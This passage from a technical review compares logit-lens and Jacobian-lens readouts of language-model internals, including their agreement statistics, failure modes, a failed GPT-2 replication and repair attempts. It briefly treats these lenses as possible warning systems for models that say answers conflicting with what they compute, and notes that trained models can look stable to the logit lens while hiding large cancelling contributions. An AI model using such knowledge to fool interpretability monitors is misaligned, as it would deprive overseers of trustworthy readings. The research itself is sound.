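For both clubs, the changes are about 1.9 times as large under the Jacobian lens as under direct projection, so the evidence points in the same direction under either lens.

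Walters and colleagues averaged such changes over the upper third of the layers in three models, separating episodes in which the model updated its answer from those in which it kept the old club. This gives twelve averages per lens, eleven of which have the same sign under both lenses. The exception is the old club's score in Gemma's failures, which changed by −0.48 under the logit lens and +3.80 under the Jacobian lens. These averages are based on nine episodes, and neither differs significantly from zero. In Qwen3-8B's failures, the old club's score fell under both lenses, but the fall was statistically significant only under the logit lens (p = 0.07 under the Jacobian lens). The choice of lens hardly affected the direction of the changes here, but it considerably affected their size.

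The two readouts agreed on these labels even though J as a whole was far from the identity, because agreement depends only on the part of J that acts between this state and these two labels. In Qwen3-8B, 48 of 4,096 directions held 90 per cent of J's squared strength, whereas the identity spreads its squared strength equally over all of them.

### A concept that nobody states

*Silent Dissent* tested the lenses on a concept the model was not about to write. Each question took two steps, such as naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. The model first answered alone, then answered again after three scripted "peers" all gave the same wrong answer. No one named the linking concept, in this case Spain. The study tested whether models that gave in to the peers still represented that concept.

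The score at each layer was 1 if the lens placed the concept among its top 100 tokens and 0 otherwise, minus the same result for an unrelated control concept. The researchers averaged it over a range of layers that they had fixed in advance. For models that gave in, the results were:

| Model | Jacobian lens | Logit lens | Lead of the Jacobian lens | Lead when comparing ranks directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
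| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.79 | Remains |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.22 | Disappears |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.19 | Reverses slightly |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.03 | Remains |

The lead was very large in the smaller Qwen model, but nearly the same in the larger Qwen model and in Gemma. The two families differed more clearly in the depth at which the concept appeared. In both Qwen models, the Jacobian lens ranked the concept high many layers before the logit lens did. In Gemma, the concept appeared only near the output, at about the same layer in both lenses.

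The size of the gap depends partly on the choice of layer. For Qwen3.6-27B and Llama, the researchers chose layers where the Jacobian lens already led on a separate set of development questions. Those two results therefore show that the lead persisted when a model gave in, but not how common such a lead is. An earlier selection rule had picked layer 62 of 64 in Qwen3.6-27B, where the Jacobian lens scored 0.73 and its lead was only 0.06, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

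The other feature is the fixed cut-off at 100, which turns a modest difference in rank into a complete disagreement. In Gemma and the larger Qwen model, the logit lens also ranked the right concept above the control, but mostly outside its top 100. *Gathered, Not Admitted* found a similar problem with the Jacobian lens alone. Scoring the same ranks in a different way moved the layer where a concept was most visible by about fifteen layers.

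Gemma's result is the most informative because its layers were chosen without reference to the logit lens. When the model kept its answer under pressure, the two lenses gave similar scores, 0.61 and 0.54. They diverged only when it gave in, with scores of 0.24 and 0.05. So agreement measured on straightforward questions may not carry over to questions where the model is about to say something that conflicts with what it has computed, which are the cases a warning system would need to catch.

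### True answers behind false ones

In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) ran a similar comparison on Minerva-7B, an Italian model. They presented a falsehood about each of 25 facts in five ways, for example by asking how many inhabitants "London, capital of France" has. The model accepted the falsehood on 29 of the 125 prompts. For each error, they checked whether the true answer appeared among a lens's top ten tokens at any layer between 61 and 94 per cent of the model's depth.

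The Jacobian lens showed the true answer in 25 of the 29 cases and the logit lens in 21. All four disagreements favored the Jacobian lens, but four are too few to show that it is better. If each disagreement were equally likely to favor either lens, all four would favor the same one with probability 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125. It would take six out of six to get below the usual threshold of 0.05. The result also depends on the cut-off, because in the four disputed cases the true answer ranked 8th or 9th under the Jacobian lens and between 17th and 21st under the logit lens.

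Davide and Collovà also removed each lens's direction for the false answer from the state during generation. This brought the true answer back in 13 of the 25 cases with the Jacobian lens's direction and 12 with the logit lens's. Gurnee and colleagues found a clearer difference on Anthropic's models, where removing the Jacobian lens's direction for an intermediate concept changed the output on multi-step questions about twice as much as removing the logit lens's. The two results don't conflict, because the models, concepts and measures all differ, but they suggest that the lenses' directions are more interchangeable in some settings than in others.

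### Correcting for chance

Two readouts can have a high raw agreement rate simply because both favour the same label. For example, if each returns "yes" for 90 per cent of questions, independently of the other, both return "yes" for 81 per cent and both return "no" for 1 per cent, so they agree on 82 per cent of questions by chance.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

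Kappa is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The two readouts above would agree on 82 per cent of questions by chance, so if they agreed on 85 per cent, kappa would be 0.03/0.18, or about 0.17. If each output "yes" half the time, chance agreement would be 50 per cent, and the same 85 per cent would give a kappa of 0.70.

None of the studies above reports kappa for its lenses, but Davide and Collovà give enough counts to calculate it for the 29 errors:

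| Depth | Both show the true answer | Only the Jacobian lens | Only the logit lens | Neither | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–35% | 8 | 6 | 4 | 11 | 66% | 0.31 |
| 35–61% | 19 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 83% | 0.56 |
| 61–94% | 21 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 86% | 0.59 |
| 94–100% | 15 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 93% | 0.86 |

Agreement rises with depth on both measures. Kappa rises most in the last stretch, although percentage agreement only goes from 86 to 93, because by then the verdicts are split more evenly and chance explains less of the agreement. Only the overall trend deserves much confidence, since with so few cases a single changed verdict can move kappa by about 0.1, and 18 of the 29 errors come from one way of presenting the falsehood.

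The agreement between two human annotators in the same paper is a useful benchmark. They judged whether the intervention had corrected the model's answers and agreed on 84 per cent of 25 cases, with a kappa of 0.68. At 61 to 94 per cent depth, the two lenses agree slightly more often than these annotators did, but with a lower kappa.

Lens readings often favor one answer across most prompts. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) used a Jacobian lens to compare five sets of words. When the prompt contained the word "morally", the moral words scored highest for nearly every pair of test sentences. A second readout with the same bias would agree almost every time. The scores still ranked moral pairs above merely normative ones, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.96. When the top-scoring set rarely changes, it is more useful to check whether the two readouts' margins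 rise and fall together across prompts, because a constant bias doesn't affect how they vary.

Suppose that, in an early layer, the logit lens labels every patch in the picture of the dog "grass", and the Jacobian lens labels 80 per cent of the grass patches "grass". The two lenses then agree on 80 per cent of the grass patches, but kappa is zero.

### Agreement by construction

Kappa cannot correct for everything the two readouts share. They start from the same state and score it with the same rows of W_U, and near the output they apply almost the same matrix. At the last layer, kappa is 1 for any model and any question, including questions the model gets wrong. Agreement between the readouts in late layers is therefore closer to a repeated measurement than to an independent check.

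In Walters and colleagues' failed episodes, for example, both lenses put the old club ahead by the final layers, matching the model's wrong answer. *Silent Dissent* reports the same limit in its first attempt to use answer letters. A coordinator told the model which letter to report, regardless of the model's own answer. The readout, taken at a layer fixed in advance, ranked the letter of the model's own answer first in none of 1,000 cases. When the model is about to write a letter it has been told to write, that letter is likely to dominate any reading that goes through the output matrix.

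Agreement is more informative in the middle layers, where δ and Jᵀδ point in clearly different directions, but even there both readouts may simply reflect the eventual answer. Suppose the model answers "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, and each readout matches its answers 85 per cent of the time, with independent errors. The readouts then agree on 74.5 per cent of questions, giving a kappa of 0.49, even though they are related only through the final answer. Calculating kappa separately for the questions the model finally answers "yes" and those it answers "no" tests for this. In this example, both values would be zero. If they stay well above zero in real data, the readouts share something that the final answer does not explain, which may be information about the question or only a bias in the rows for "yes" and "no".

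## How direct readouts mislead in the middle layers

The logit lens ranks the labels at every layer, even where the state holds nothing that can be decoded with the output matrix. High and low scores from the middle layers are equally hard to interpret. A high-ranked label may come from a format mismatch or a fixed bias toward one word, or it may be a real intermediate answer that later layers replace.

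### Features that change direction

The format of the states drifts from layer to layer, so the output matrix decodes earlier states inaccurately. The tuned lens corrects for this drift. Belrose and colleagues measured it in Pythia 12B by comparing the layers' covariance matrices, which describe how the states vary along different directions. The last layer's matrix often differed sharply from those before it. Two dimensions with very high variance, which first appear at layer 4, hid the more gradual drift until the researchers removed them.

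A tuned lens trained on one layer usually worked almost as well on neighbouring layers, but it lost more accuracy when the two layers' covariances were less alike (rank correlation −0.78 between similarity and lost accuracy). So the drift in covariance across layers affects how accurately a lens can read them.

Belrose and colleagues also measured token bias. They averaged the lens's probability for each token over many positions, did the same for the model's final output, and took the KL divergence between the two averages. A lens can be wrong at every position and still have zero bias, as long as its average probability for each token matches the model's. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens had a bias of 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared differed by 0.0068 bits. A bias of 4 bits would result if the lens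 gave the model's usual tokens a sixteenth of their proper probability and spread the rest over tokens that the model almost never predicts.

This bias undermines the popular reading of the logit lens as a record of the model updating its beliefs. Anyone who knows which words the lens underrates at layer 10 can predict that those words' scores will rise in later layers, whatever the prompt. Belrose and colleagues argue that a belief responding to new evidence shouldn't change in a predictable direction.

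The lens failed outright in some models. On a sample text, it gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top token was often the input token in more than half the layers.

Those models date from 2021 and 2022, and newer ones vary. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) compared three models on a prompt to describe a sport without naming it. At layer 42 of one model, the Jacobian lens gave the unnamed sport a probability of 0.54, while the logit lens returned punctuation fragments with probabilities of about 0.001. In Huginn-0125, which runs the same layers repeatedly, the logit lens showed the right word throughout, though weakly. These readings are illustrations selected as typical, so they show that models differ but not how common either pattern is.

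One check is to correct for the drift with a tuned lens and see whether the labels change. Chlenski and colleagues did this for yes/no questions and found no sign that the correction changed their results much, although they used only 100 test prompts and one training run. If a correction does reverse many labels, the uncorrected readings probably reflect the format more than the question.

### Answers that arrive late

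*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) argues that the model writes most of the answer onto the output directions near the end of the network. The drift account suggests that the answer is already in the middle layers and only needs the right translation.

Suppose the state is (0, 3) and the output matrix reads only the first number, so the direct reading is zero. Later layers could rotate the state to (3, 0), which keeps its length at 3. A lens that undoes the rotation would then recover the 3 that was already in the state. Later layers could instead add (4, 0), which gives (4, 3), with a length of 5. The 4 in the final reading would then come from the later layers.

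Oskin trained nine 12-layer models the size of the smallest GPT-2 and measured the five that trained successfully. Between layers 8 and 11, the best-fitting rotation explained 38 per cent of the change in the states. About 64 per cent of the later state was perpendicular to the rotated earlier one. The states also grew in length by a factor of 1.74, and a rotation cannot change their length. On average, the model's final choice became the logit lens's top token and stayed there from layer 9.2. At 39 per cent of positions, this happened only at the last layer.

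The two accounts are compatible because the coordinates also change. In Oskin's models, concept directions turned by about 29 degrees per layer. A single rotation fitted to ordinary states predicted their positions at the next layer with an R² of 0.93, compared with 0.76 for assuming they had not moved. But this turning stayed within the part of the stream that the output matrix hardly reads.

Oskin's explanation is that attention averages vectors from different positions. If those vectors carried next-word predictions, averaging would blend the predictions of neighbouring words. To test this, Oskin turned the vectors by 10 degrees towards the output directions before attention averaged them. This damaged the model's predictions 64 times as much as a random turn of the same size. When each position kept its own turned vector instead of an average, the ratio fell to 1.05. The experiment is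 better evidence than the angles, since unrelated directions in a space of hundreds of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular.

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) similarly reports that, on prompts with a constrained answer, the part of the stream that the output matrix can use had fewer than 20 effective dimensions out of many thousands. A blank reading in the middle layers may therefore mean that the model is working normally.

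However, an answer written in a late layer may have been determined earlier. In the toy example, the later layers may compute the 4 from the 3, in which case the state (0, 3) already determined the answer. A trained lens could learn the same step and predict the answer early. Oskin points out that no decoder can distinguish a model that rotated its answer into place from one that added it, because the final state is the same either way.

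Clear readings can also hide what a model is doing. Oskin trained further models with a penalty that made every layer's reading point towards the final answer. The six usable ones performed almost as well as ordinary models. But their feedforward steps added 9,103 to the answer's logit on average, compared with 255 in the ordinary models, and attention subtracted 8,113. Someone who looked only at the logit lens would see a stable answer at every layer and miss that these large contributions were mostly cancelling out.

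These findings come from one author's experiments on small models. Oskin cites a related study of six instruction-tuned models in which the change that no rotation could explain peaked at the final step. That result fits the argument, but the study didn't measure whether that change carries the answer.

### The same answer for every question

A more basic problem with a small label set is that the lens may return the same label whatever the question. In *Modalens*, Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues (2026) documented this in MedGemma-27B, a Google medical model that reads images and text. They gave it a chest X-ray, usually with the radiologist's report, and asked yes/no questions such as whether the X-ray showed a particular finding. They then replaced the X-ray with one from another examination. When instructed to answer yes or no, the model changed its answer in 4.26 per cent of trials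 with the report and 20.94 per cent without it.

To find the depth at which the report took effect, they applied the logit lens at every layer and compared "yes" with "no". At 37 of the 61 layers, the lens gave the same answer on every trial.

Raw agreement with the model's final answer can hide the fact that a readout gives the same answer to every question. Suppose the model answers "no" to 80 questions and "yes" to 20. A readout that always outputs "no" agrees with the model on 80 per cent of them. Another readout matches 60 of the 80 "no" answers and 12 of the 20 "yes" answers, or 72 per cent overall. The second readout scores lower, even though it is the only one that responds to the question.

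Balanced agreement corrects for this by giving the two answers equal weight:

balanced agreement = ½ × (share of "yes" answers matched + share of "no" answers matched)

The stuck readout scores ½ × (0 + 1) = 0.5, as any constant readout does. The other readout scores ½ × (0.6 + 0.75) = 0.675.

In MedGemma, balanced agreement rose to 0.648 at layer 25, then fell and stayed within 0.002 of 0.5 from layer 28 to layer 45. The lens beat both this baseline and the best constant guess only from layer 46 onward. At layer 46, balanced agreement was 0.909 with the report and 0.760 without it. Raw agreement was 0.95 and 0.93, respectively, which would have made the two conditions look almost equally readable.

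At layer 25, swapping the X-ray moved the margin between "yes" and "no" by about the same small amount with the report (0.04) as without it (0.05). Yet the swap changed the lens's answer in 20.0 per cent of trials with the report and only 0.7 per cent without it. The report probably happened to bring many margins close to zero, where even a tiny change reverses the label. Without the baselines, a reader could wrongly conclude from a chart of the results that the model compares the image with the report at layer 25 and then follows the report.

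Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues may have made the middle layers look worse by scoring lower-case "yes" and "no", since the model gives nearly all its probability to the capitalized forms. They also tried a tuned lens, which was less accurate than the logit lens on two other medical datasets (0.661 against 0.710, and 0.673 against 0.731). They made this comparison at the last layer, where the logit lens's accuracy equalled the model's own, so it provides little evidence about the middle layers.

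*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* found the same fault with "dog" and "cat". On pictures of cats, the logit lens ranked "dog" above "cat" on the cat's own patches until about layer 45 of 78. The study therefore scored the readout by the share of dog patches where "dog" ranked higher minus the share of cat patches where it did. This score equals 2 × balanced accuracy − 1, so a readout that always favors the same word scores zero. The logit lens's score fell to about zero near layer 25 and again at layers 41 to 43, and the lens was unreliable before about layer 50.

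### Does the model decide at one layer?

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, use the logit lens to argue that a model commits to its answer abruptly. They tested four open models (2 to 8 billion parameters) on 100 multiple-choice questions from each of four datasets, and ranked the letters A to D at every layer. They define the hard decision layer as the one where the average rank of the model's eventual choice improves most. In Qwen3-4B this was always layer 25. On one dataset, the accuracy of the readings jumped from 26 to 87 per cent at that layer, compared with a final accuracy of 86 per cent.

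The jump is real, but it may mark where the answer becomes readable, not necessarily where the model decides. Accuracy before the jump was close to 25 per cent, which is what we would expect if the lens always ranked "A" first and the correct answers were spread evenly over the letters. Just before the jump on that dataset, the eventual choice had an average rank of 2.42. An undecided model would give about 2.5, but so would a lens that ranked the letters in the same order for every question.

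Two further results fit the idea that this layer mainly converts an answer into a letter. The jump occurred at nearly the same depth for commonsense and graduate-level science questions, although one might expect the harder questions to need more layers. It was also less sharp when the labels were Roman numerals than when they were letters or ordinary digits. In Llama-3.1-8B, the eventual choice still had an average rank of 1.97 after the jump on one dataset, so "decision" is too strong a word there. The jump is also defined as the steepest step in the curve, which even a gradual curve has, so the definition makes the commitment seem more sudden.

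It helps to test claims of this kind by randomly shuffling the model's final answers among the questions and recomputing the agreement many times. A readout that gives the same answer to every question gets the same score before and after shuffling. In the earlier example, the readout that matched 72 per cent of answers would match about 61 per cent on average after shuffling. That average is the chance agreement in Cohen's kappa, and the spread across shuffles shows how much agreement varies by luck.

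Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues shuffled their data to test another measure of when a model decides, the layer after which the lens's answer stops changing. The median was layer 26 with the report and 23 without it. The typical difference was three layers both when they compared the same case with and without the report and when they paired each case with a random other case. The first comparison had suggested that the report delayed the decision, but the second showed that the measure gave no information about individual cases. A lens will also appear to settle early if it gets stuck on what later turns out to be the model's answer.

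### Answers that later layers replace

A middle layer sometimes represents an answer that later layers replace. A readout that shows this answer describes the layer's state correctly but doesn't match the model's final output.

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) looked for this in letter counting, which is surprisingly hard for language models. They tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", with correct answers split evenly among 1, 2 and 3. Accuracy was close to the 33 per cent expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models mostly answered "1", while the Llama models' answers were nearly random.

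Yet linear probes trained on the state at the word's last token could recover the correct count. At most layers, they were right more than 80 per cent of the time on words they had not seen in training. They could recover the count even when the model went on to give a wrong answer. Probe accuracy was lower at the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the number, at least in Qwen2.5-3B. So some of the information seems to be lost between the word and the answer.

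These early counts came from the probes, but the next claim, that the last layers suppress the right answer, rests on the logit lens. On about 100 wrong answers per model, Datta and colleagues tracked how far the probability of the model's answer exceeded that of the correct one. In Qwen2.5-3B, attention in the last layer widened this gap by about 9 percentage points and the feedforward step by another 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, nearly all the widening, about 7.5 points, came from the last feedforward step.

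This gap is weak evidence of suppression. Suppose a middle layer gives "1" a probability of 0.02 and the correct "2" a probability of 0.01, and the last layer gives them 0.60 and 0.30. The gap grows from 0.01 to 0.30, but "1" is twice as likely as "2" at both layers, which is a logit margin of 0.69. The last layer may only have moved probability from unrelated words to numbers. The gap must also be positive at the last layer, because the researchers selected prompts that the model got wrong. A clearer sign of suppression would be a logit margin that favours the correct count at one layer and the wrong count at a later one.

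Components that lower the right answer's score aren't unusual either. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) added up every component's contribution to the token a model predicted. In the median of 18 models, the contributions against that token totalled seven times the net contribution in its favour. A component that lowers the correct count's score therefore didn't necessarily cause the error.

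Datta and colleagues also used activation patching, which doesn't depend on the lens. They copied part of the model's state from a run on one prompt into a run on an altered prompt and checked whether the original answer returned. In Qwen2.5-3B, patching in one attention head from the last layer made the result 10 to 15 per cent worse. This supports some late suppression, but it is a modest effect in one model.

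The Minerva experiment by Davide and Collovà is better evidence that a direct readout can reveal an answer that later layers replace, because the logit lens itself showed the correct answer in most of the cases where the model's output was wrong.

An answer that later layers replace isn't necessarily the better one. When Llama-2 translates the French word for "flower" into Chinese, its middle layers give the English word, and replacing that word is part of doing the task correctly. Treating reversals as signs of error would require evidence that they are more common before wrong answers than before right ones. *The Hard Decision Layer* describes a result from Llama-3.1-8B in which the earlier answers may have been better. The letters read at layer 23 were right on 41 of 100 graduate-level questions, compared with 32 for the final answers. With so few questions, the difference could easily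 be luck.

### Low scores and missing information

A label with a low rank may only have fallen below an arbitrary cut-off, so the low rank doesn't show that the model lacks the information. In *Silent Dissent*, moving the cut-off from the top 100 tokens to the top 500 reduced the Jacobian lens's lead in Gemma from 0.19 to 0.07. In a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, rank 500 is still within the top 0.5 per cent.

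The information may also be in a format that the output matrix misses entirely. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin examined pairs of components in which one feeds into the other. Scoring the first through the output matrix and the second in its own layer's terms gave a correlation of −0.02, as if the components were unconnected. Scoring both in the second component's terms gave a correlation of 0.28, and real connections beat random ones in 76 per cent of cases.

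Oskin's method may offer a substitute for the output matrix that needs no training. Inserting a token at a fixed position in many texts and averaging the resulting states at the layer of interest gives a reference direction for that token at that layer. A yes/no question would need only two sets of runs, one for each answer. However, these directions represent the word as an input, which may differ from how the model represents a word it is about to output.

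Probes can also mislead. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues trained one on MedGemma's states at layer 20, and it had an AUROC of 0.792 on their original test patients. They then fixed every detail of the procedure and ran it once on 650 new patients, where the AUROC was 0.458, no better than chance. From the first result alone, they might have concluded that layer 20 contained a usable signal. The second result doesn't prove that the signal is absent, because another probe might find it.

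Interventions can show what the model uses without any decoding. In 400 cases, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues blocked attention to the report from a chosen layer upwards and then swapped the X-ray:

| First layer at which attention to the report is blocked | Answers that change with the X-ray |
|---|---|
| Never blocked | 1.50% |
| 0 | 7.75% |
| 20 | 12.25% |
| 22 | 14.00% |
| 28 | 2.00% |
| No report in the prompt | 12.00% |

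Blocking from layer 32 or later had no effect, so by then the model must already have copied whatever it needs from the report to other positions. But the logit lens stayed at chance until layer 46, so anyone relying on it would have placed the report's influence at least 14 layers too late.

Interventions need controls as much as readouts do. Blocking attention to the question also made answers change with the X-ray, but only from layers 22 to 27, probably because the model lacked information about what to answer. The researchers therefore limit their claim about the report to layers 0 to 20. In another test, copying states from a run without the report into a run with it changed up to 12.25 per cent of answers. Copying states from a different patient changed 14.07 per cent, so the effect was not specific to the case.

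### Where the logit lens still works

These failures mostly affect the early and middle layers, and *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* likewise criticizes the logit lens for its readings from earlier layers. The Jacobian lens also gives noisy readings in roughly the first third of the model.

The logit lens can be the better choice near the output. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* repeated its dog and cat test on three smaller Qwen models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The Jacobian lens separated the animals only weakly in the two larger models and only in the last layers of the smallest. The logit lens gave the stronger signal in the late layers of all three.

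The logit lens also takes little enough compute that researchers can calibrate it before use. With saved states from a few hundred prompts, they can find the first layer where it beats a constant guess and ignore readings from earlier layers. The calibration should use the same kind of prompt as the study, because MedGemma's readings at layer 46 were much less reliable without the report than with it.

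## How gradient-based readouts mislead, and the attempts to repair them

Gradient-based readouts account for the later layers only through a linear approximation, which can favour the wrong answer. Several projects in 2026 tried to reduce these errors by computing the derivatives differently or averaging different ones. They reported their results in preprints and informal posts.

### When the slope gives the wrong answer

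Suppose the state at some layer is a single number h, and the later layers turn it into a final margin for "Yes" over "No" of

m(h) = h² − 3

At h = 1 the margin is −2, so the model answers "No". The derivative, 2h, is 2 here, and multiplying it by the state gives a score of +2 in favour of "Yes". The derivative is correct, since raising h to 1.1 changes the margin to −1.79, close to the −1.8 that the slope predicts. The mistake is to treat the effect of a small change as the answer the whole state supports. The score is 2h², so it favours "Yes" at every state except zero, although the model answers "No" whenever h is between −1.73 and 1.73.

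Averaging the slopes produces different errors. If the lens averages over two texts with h = 1 and h = 3, the average slope is 4 and the score is 4h. This score still gives "Yes" at h = 1, and at h = −2 it gives −8, a strong "No", although the true margin is +1.

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* notes that a local linear approximation is accurate over a smaller range where the function curves more strongly, so such errors are more likely there.

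A gradient can also miss a feature that decided the answer. This happens when the output has levelled off, which researchers call saturation. Suppose the margin is 2 tanh(h), a curve that rises steeply near zero and flattens out at 2:

| State h | True margin | Slope | Slope × state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 1.57 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 0.0004 | 0.002 |

Setting h to zero would reduce the margin to zero in both cases, so the whole margin depends on this feature. But the state with the larger margin gets a score about 400 times smaller.

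Attention can saturate in this way. A softmax produces the attention weights, so the derivative of a weight p with respect to its own score is p(1 − p). If a head puts 99.9 per cent of its weight on one position, that derivative is only about 0.001, even if the answer depends entirely on the information the head copies from that position.

Averaging the slope over prompts reduces this problem. If h is 0.5 in one text out of ten and 5 in the others, the average slope is about 0.16, and the score at h = 5 rises from 0.002 to 0.79. The Jacobian lens can therefore detect a saturated feature if the feature is unsaturated in enough of the texts used to fit the lens. For a single prompt, a more direct check is to set the feature to zero or its average value and rerun the later layers.

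### What a local gradient adds from the rest of the prompt

A local gradient comes from a completed run of the model, so it depends on what the later layers computed on that prompt. The gradient can therefore show the final answer at a layer that has not computed it.

Suppose the final margin is h × c. The state h records only that the question calls for a yes or no, and it equals 1 on every prompt. The later layers compute c from other positions, giving +2 when the correct answer is "Yes" and −2 when the correct answer is "No". The derivative with respect to h is c, so the sign of the score always matches the final answer. But h is the same in both cases, so it contains no information about which answer is correct.

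A simple test can check for this in a real model. In models that don't add position information to the residual stream, all prompts ending in the same token start with the same vector at the last position. A fixed map applied to this vector must give every such prompt the same margin, while a local gradient readout may give each a different one. If the gradient readout's margins predict the final answers before the first layer, the information must come from the gradient.

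This makes local gradients poor evidence of when a model computes its answer. The same property isn't necessarily a drawback in an error detector, which can use any information from the completed run.

The Jacobian lens avoids the problem because its matrix is the same for every prompt. In the example, c averages to zero if the two answers are equally common, so the lens correctly shows no preference. But a fixed matrix can't account for how a state's effect depends on the prompt. Suppose a state encodes that Lake Superior is larger than Lake Huron. This should push the model towards "Yes" if the question asks whether Superior is larger, and towards "No" if it asks whether Superior is smaller. If the state is the same in both cases, the lens gives the same reading, while a local gradient can reflect the difference.

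Extreme values can also distort the average. Suppose a small change in some direction raises the margin by 1 unit at 127 positions in a 128-token text and lowers it by 200 at the remaining one. That one position makes the average effect negative, at (127 − 200)/128, or about −0.57, while the median is still 1. Gurnee and colleagues found little difference between the mean and the median in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but results from GPT-2 suggest that noisy positions can matter a great deal in other models.

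### The failed replication on GPT-2

The failed replication compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens on the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 124 million parameters. A self-described beginner ran it with AI-written code, but checked the implementation in two ways. Replacing the lens matrix with the identity reproduced the logit lens exactly. The derivatives also matched the measured effects of small changes to within about one part in a million, so a basic error in them is unlikely.

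The main test used 60 prompts held out from fitting the lens and compared, at each layer, the rank each lens gave to the model's final top token. The Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers. Its median rank was in the thousands in the early layers and between about 5 and 38 in the last two, while the logit lens's median rank stayed between 1 and 43 throughout. Fitting the lens on 150 texts instead of 30 made almost no difference. In GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, the Jacobian lens did worse at 22 of 23 layers and effectively tied at the other, where the median ranks were 220 and 221.

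A second test, at layer 9, compared the log-probabilities that the Jacobian lens and the logit lens assigned to each of the next five tokens of the text. The Jacobian lens's were 8 to 9 nats (natural-log units) lower, which makes the probabilities roughly 3,000 to 8,000 times lower. In GPT-2 medium the gap was smaller, but it grew from 5.0 nats for the first token to 7.3 for the fifth.

Some of the logit lens's success came from favouring common words. The final output step adds a fixed amount to each token's score, whatever the state, and this amount had a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of the token's frequency. Even an uninformative state can therefore give common tokens a high rank. Subtracting the fixed amounts worsened the logit lens's median rank at the first layer from 43 to 910 and the Jacobian lens's from 2,759 to 40,992, so the logit lens still did better. Random scores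 would give a median rank of about 25,000 in a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The Jacobian lens did worse than that after the subtraction, which suggests a systematic distortion rather than noise alone.

Another attempt to improve the lens showed that a good rank can be misleading. Keeping only the largest 1 per cent of the entries in each lens matrix made the Jacobian lens win at 7 of 11 layers. But its top five tokens were all filler such as commas and spaces, and only nine different tokens came first across the 60 prompts. The entries that were kept belonged to two of GPT-2's three known outlier dimensions, in which the states have far larger values than elsewhere. The ranks improved because the lens favoured common tokens. An outlier dimension with a nearly constant value could similarly add a constant bias towards one label in a yes/no readout.

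The most useful change was to leave out the first few positions of each text when fitting the lens. Petrowitsch and colleagues explain that the official code skips the first 16 because they act as attention sinks: they attract a large share of attention and have unusual statistics. In GPT-2, skipping more positions improved the Jacobian lens's median rank, averaged over the early layers:

| Positions skipped | Average median rank |
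|---|---|
| 0 | 8,320 |
| 16 | 1,937 |
| 32 | 408 |

This is a twentyfold improvement, but the lens still lost to the logit lens at every layer.

Defenders of the Jacobian lens can reply that it is not meant to recover the next token. It was also worse at this than the logit lens through most of Sonnet 4.5's layers, so its worse result on the first test is compatible with Gurnee and colleagues' main claim, which is about unstated concepts.

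The reply is weaker for the second test, because the lens averages over effects on later positions. But the test scored the exact words of one continuation, which the lens is not designed to predict, and it used only layer 9, where the logit lens already works well in this model. A fairer test would have checked whether the lens could find unstated intermediate concepts, but GPT-2 may be too small to answer enough two-step questions correctly for that.

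The reply also does not explain why the lens did so badly. *JLence* found that at layer 19 of Qwen2.5-7B, the Jacobian lens's top token matched the model's output more often than the logit lens's did, so the method does not inevitably give very poor next-token predictions. The large gain from skipping early positions suggests that the average itself was part of the problem. The replication gives good reason to test a newly fitted lens on known cases before trusting it on a new model, though it does not refute the claim about intermediate concepts.

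### Choosing what to average and where to aim

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* proposes averaging over only the positions with the largest Jacobians. Many positions have little effect on the output, and the preprint argues that including them mostly adds noise. Keeping the top 10 to 20 per cent made the lens substantially better at showing the correct intermediate concepts.

Filtering by size assumes that large Jacobians are reliable. In the example above, it would keep the position with an effect of −200 first. It therefore makes more sense to filter after removing attention sinks and other known sources of trouble.

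The researchers also tried to separate the lens's short-term predictions from its more lasting concepts. One version kept only each position's effect on itself, and another removed that effect. They expected each version to strengthen one ability and weaken the other, but both improved or declined together. Choosing pairs of positions in this way therefore doesn't yet produce a pure "concept lens".

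Another repair is to measure the effect on a state closer to the layer under study. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* tested this on Ouro, a model that passes its state through the same layers several times. A lens that treated all the passes as one long transformer and targeted the final state missed meaningful content. Lenses that targeted the end of each loop could read this content from the second loop onwards.

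This works in Ouro because the output matrix is trained to read the state at the end of every loop. In an ordinary transformer, it is trained to read only the final state, so a nearer target brings back the format problem that affects the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues move the target only slightly nearer, to the state just before the last layer.

The signal also weakens with distance from the target, so the study had to compare readings at equal distances from their targets. An ordinary Jacobian lens uses the same target for every layer, which puts each layer at a different distance from it. If a label appears to grow stronger with depth, some of that growth may come from the approximation improving as layers get closer to the target.

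### The R-lens

The R-lens changes the derivatives themselves. Its developers suspected that errors build up as backpropagation passes through many layers, turning the early layers' readings into noise even if their states contain useful concepts. They borrowed a fix from layer-wise relevance propagation, a family of methods that divide an output among its inputs so that the shares add up to that output.

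The R-lens applies three rules during the backward pass:

1. Treat the divisor in each residual-stream normalization as a constant. This extends to the skipped layers the solution that other researchers use for the final normalization.
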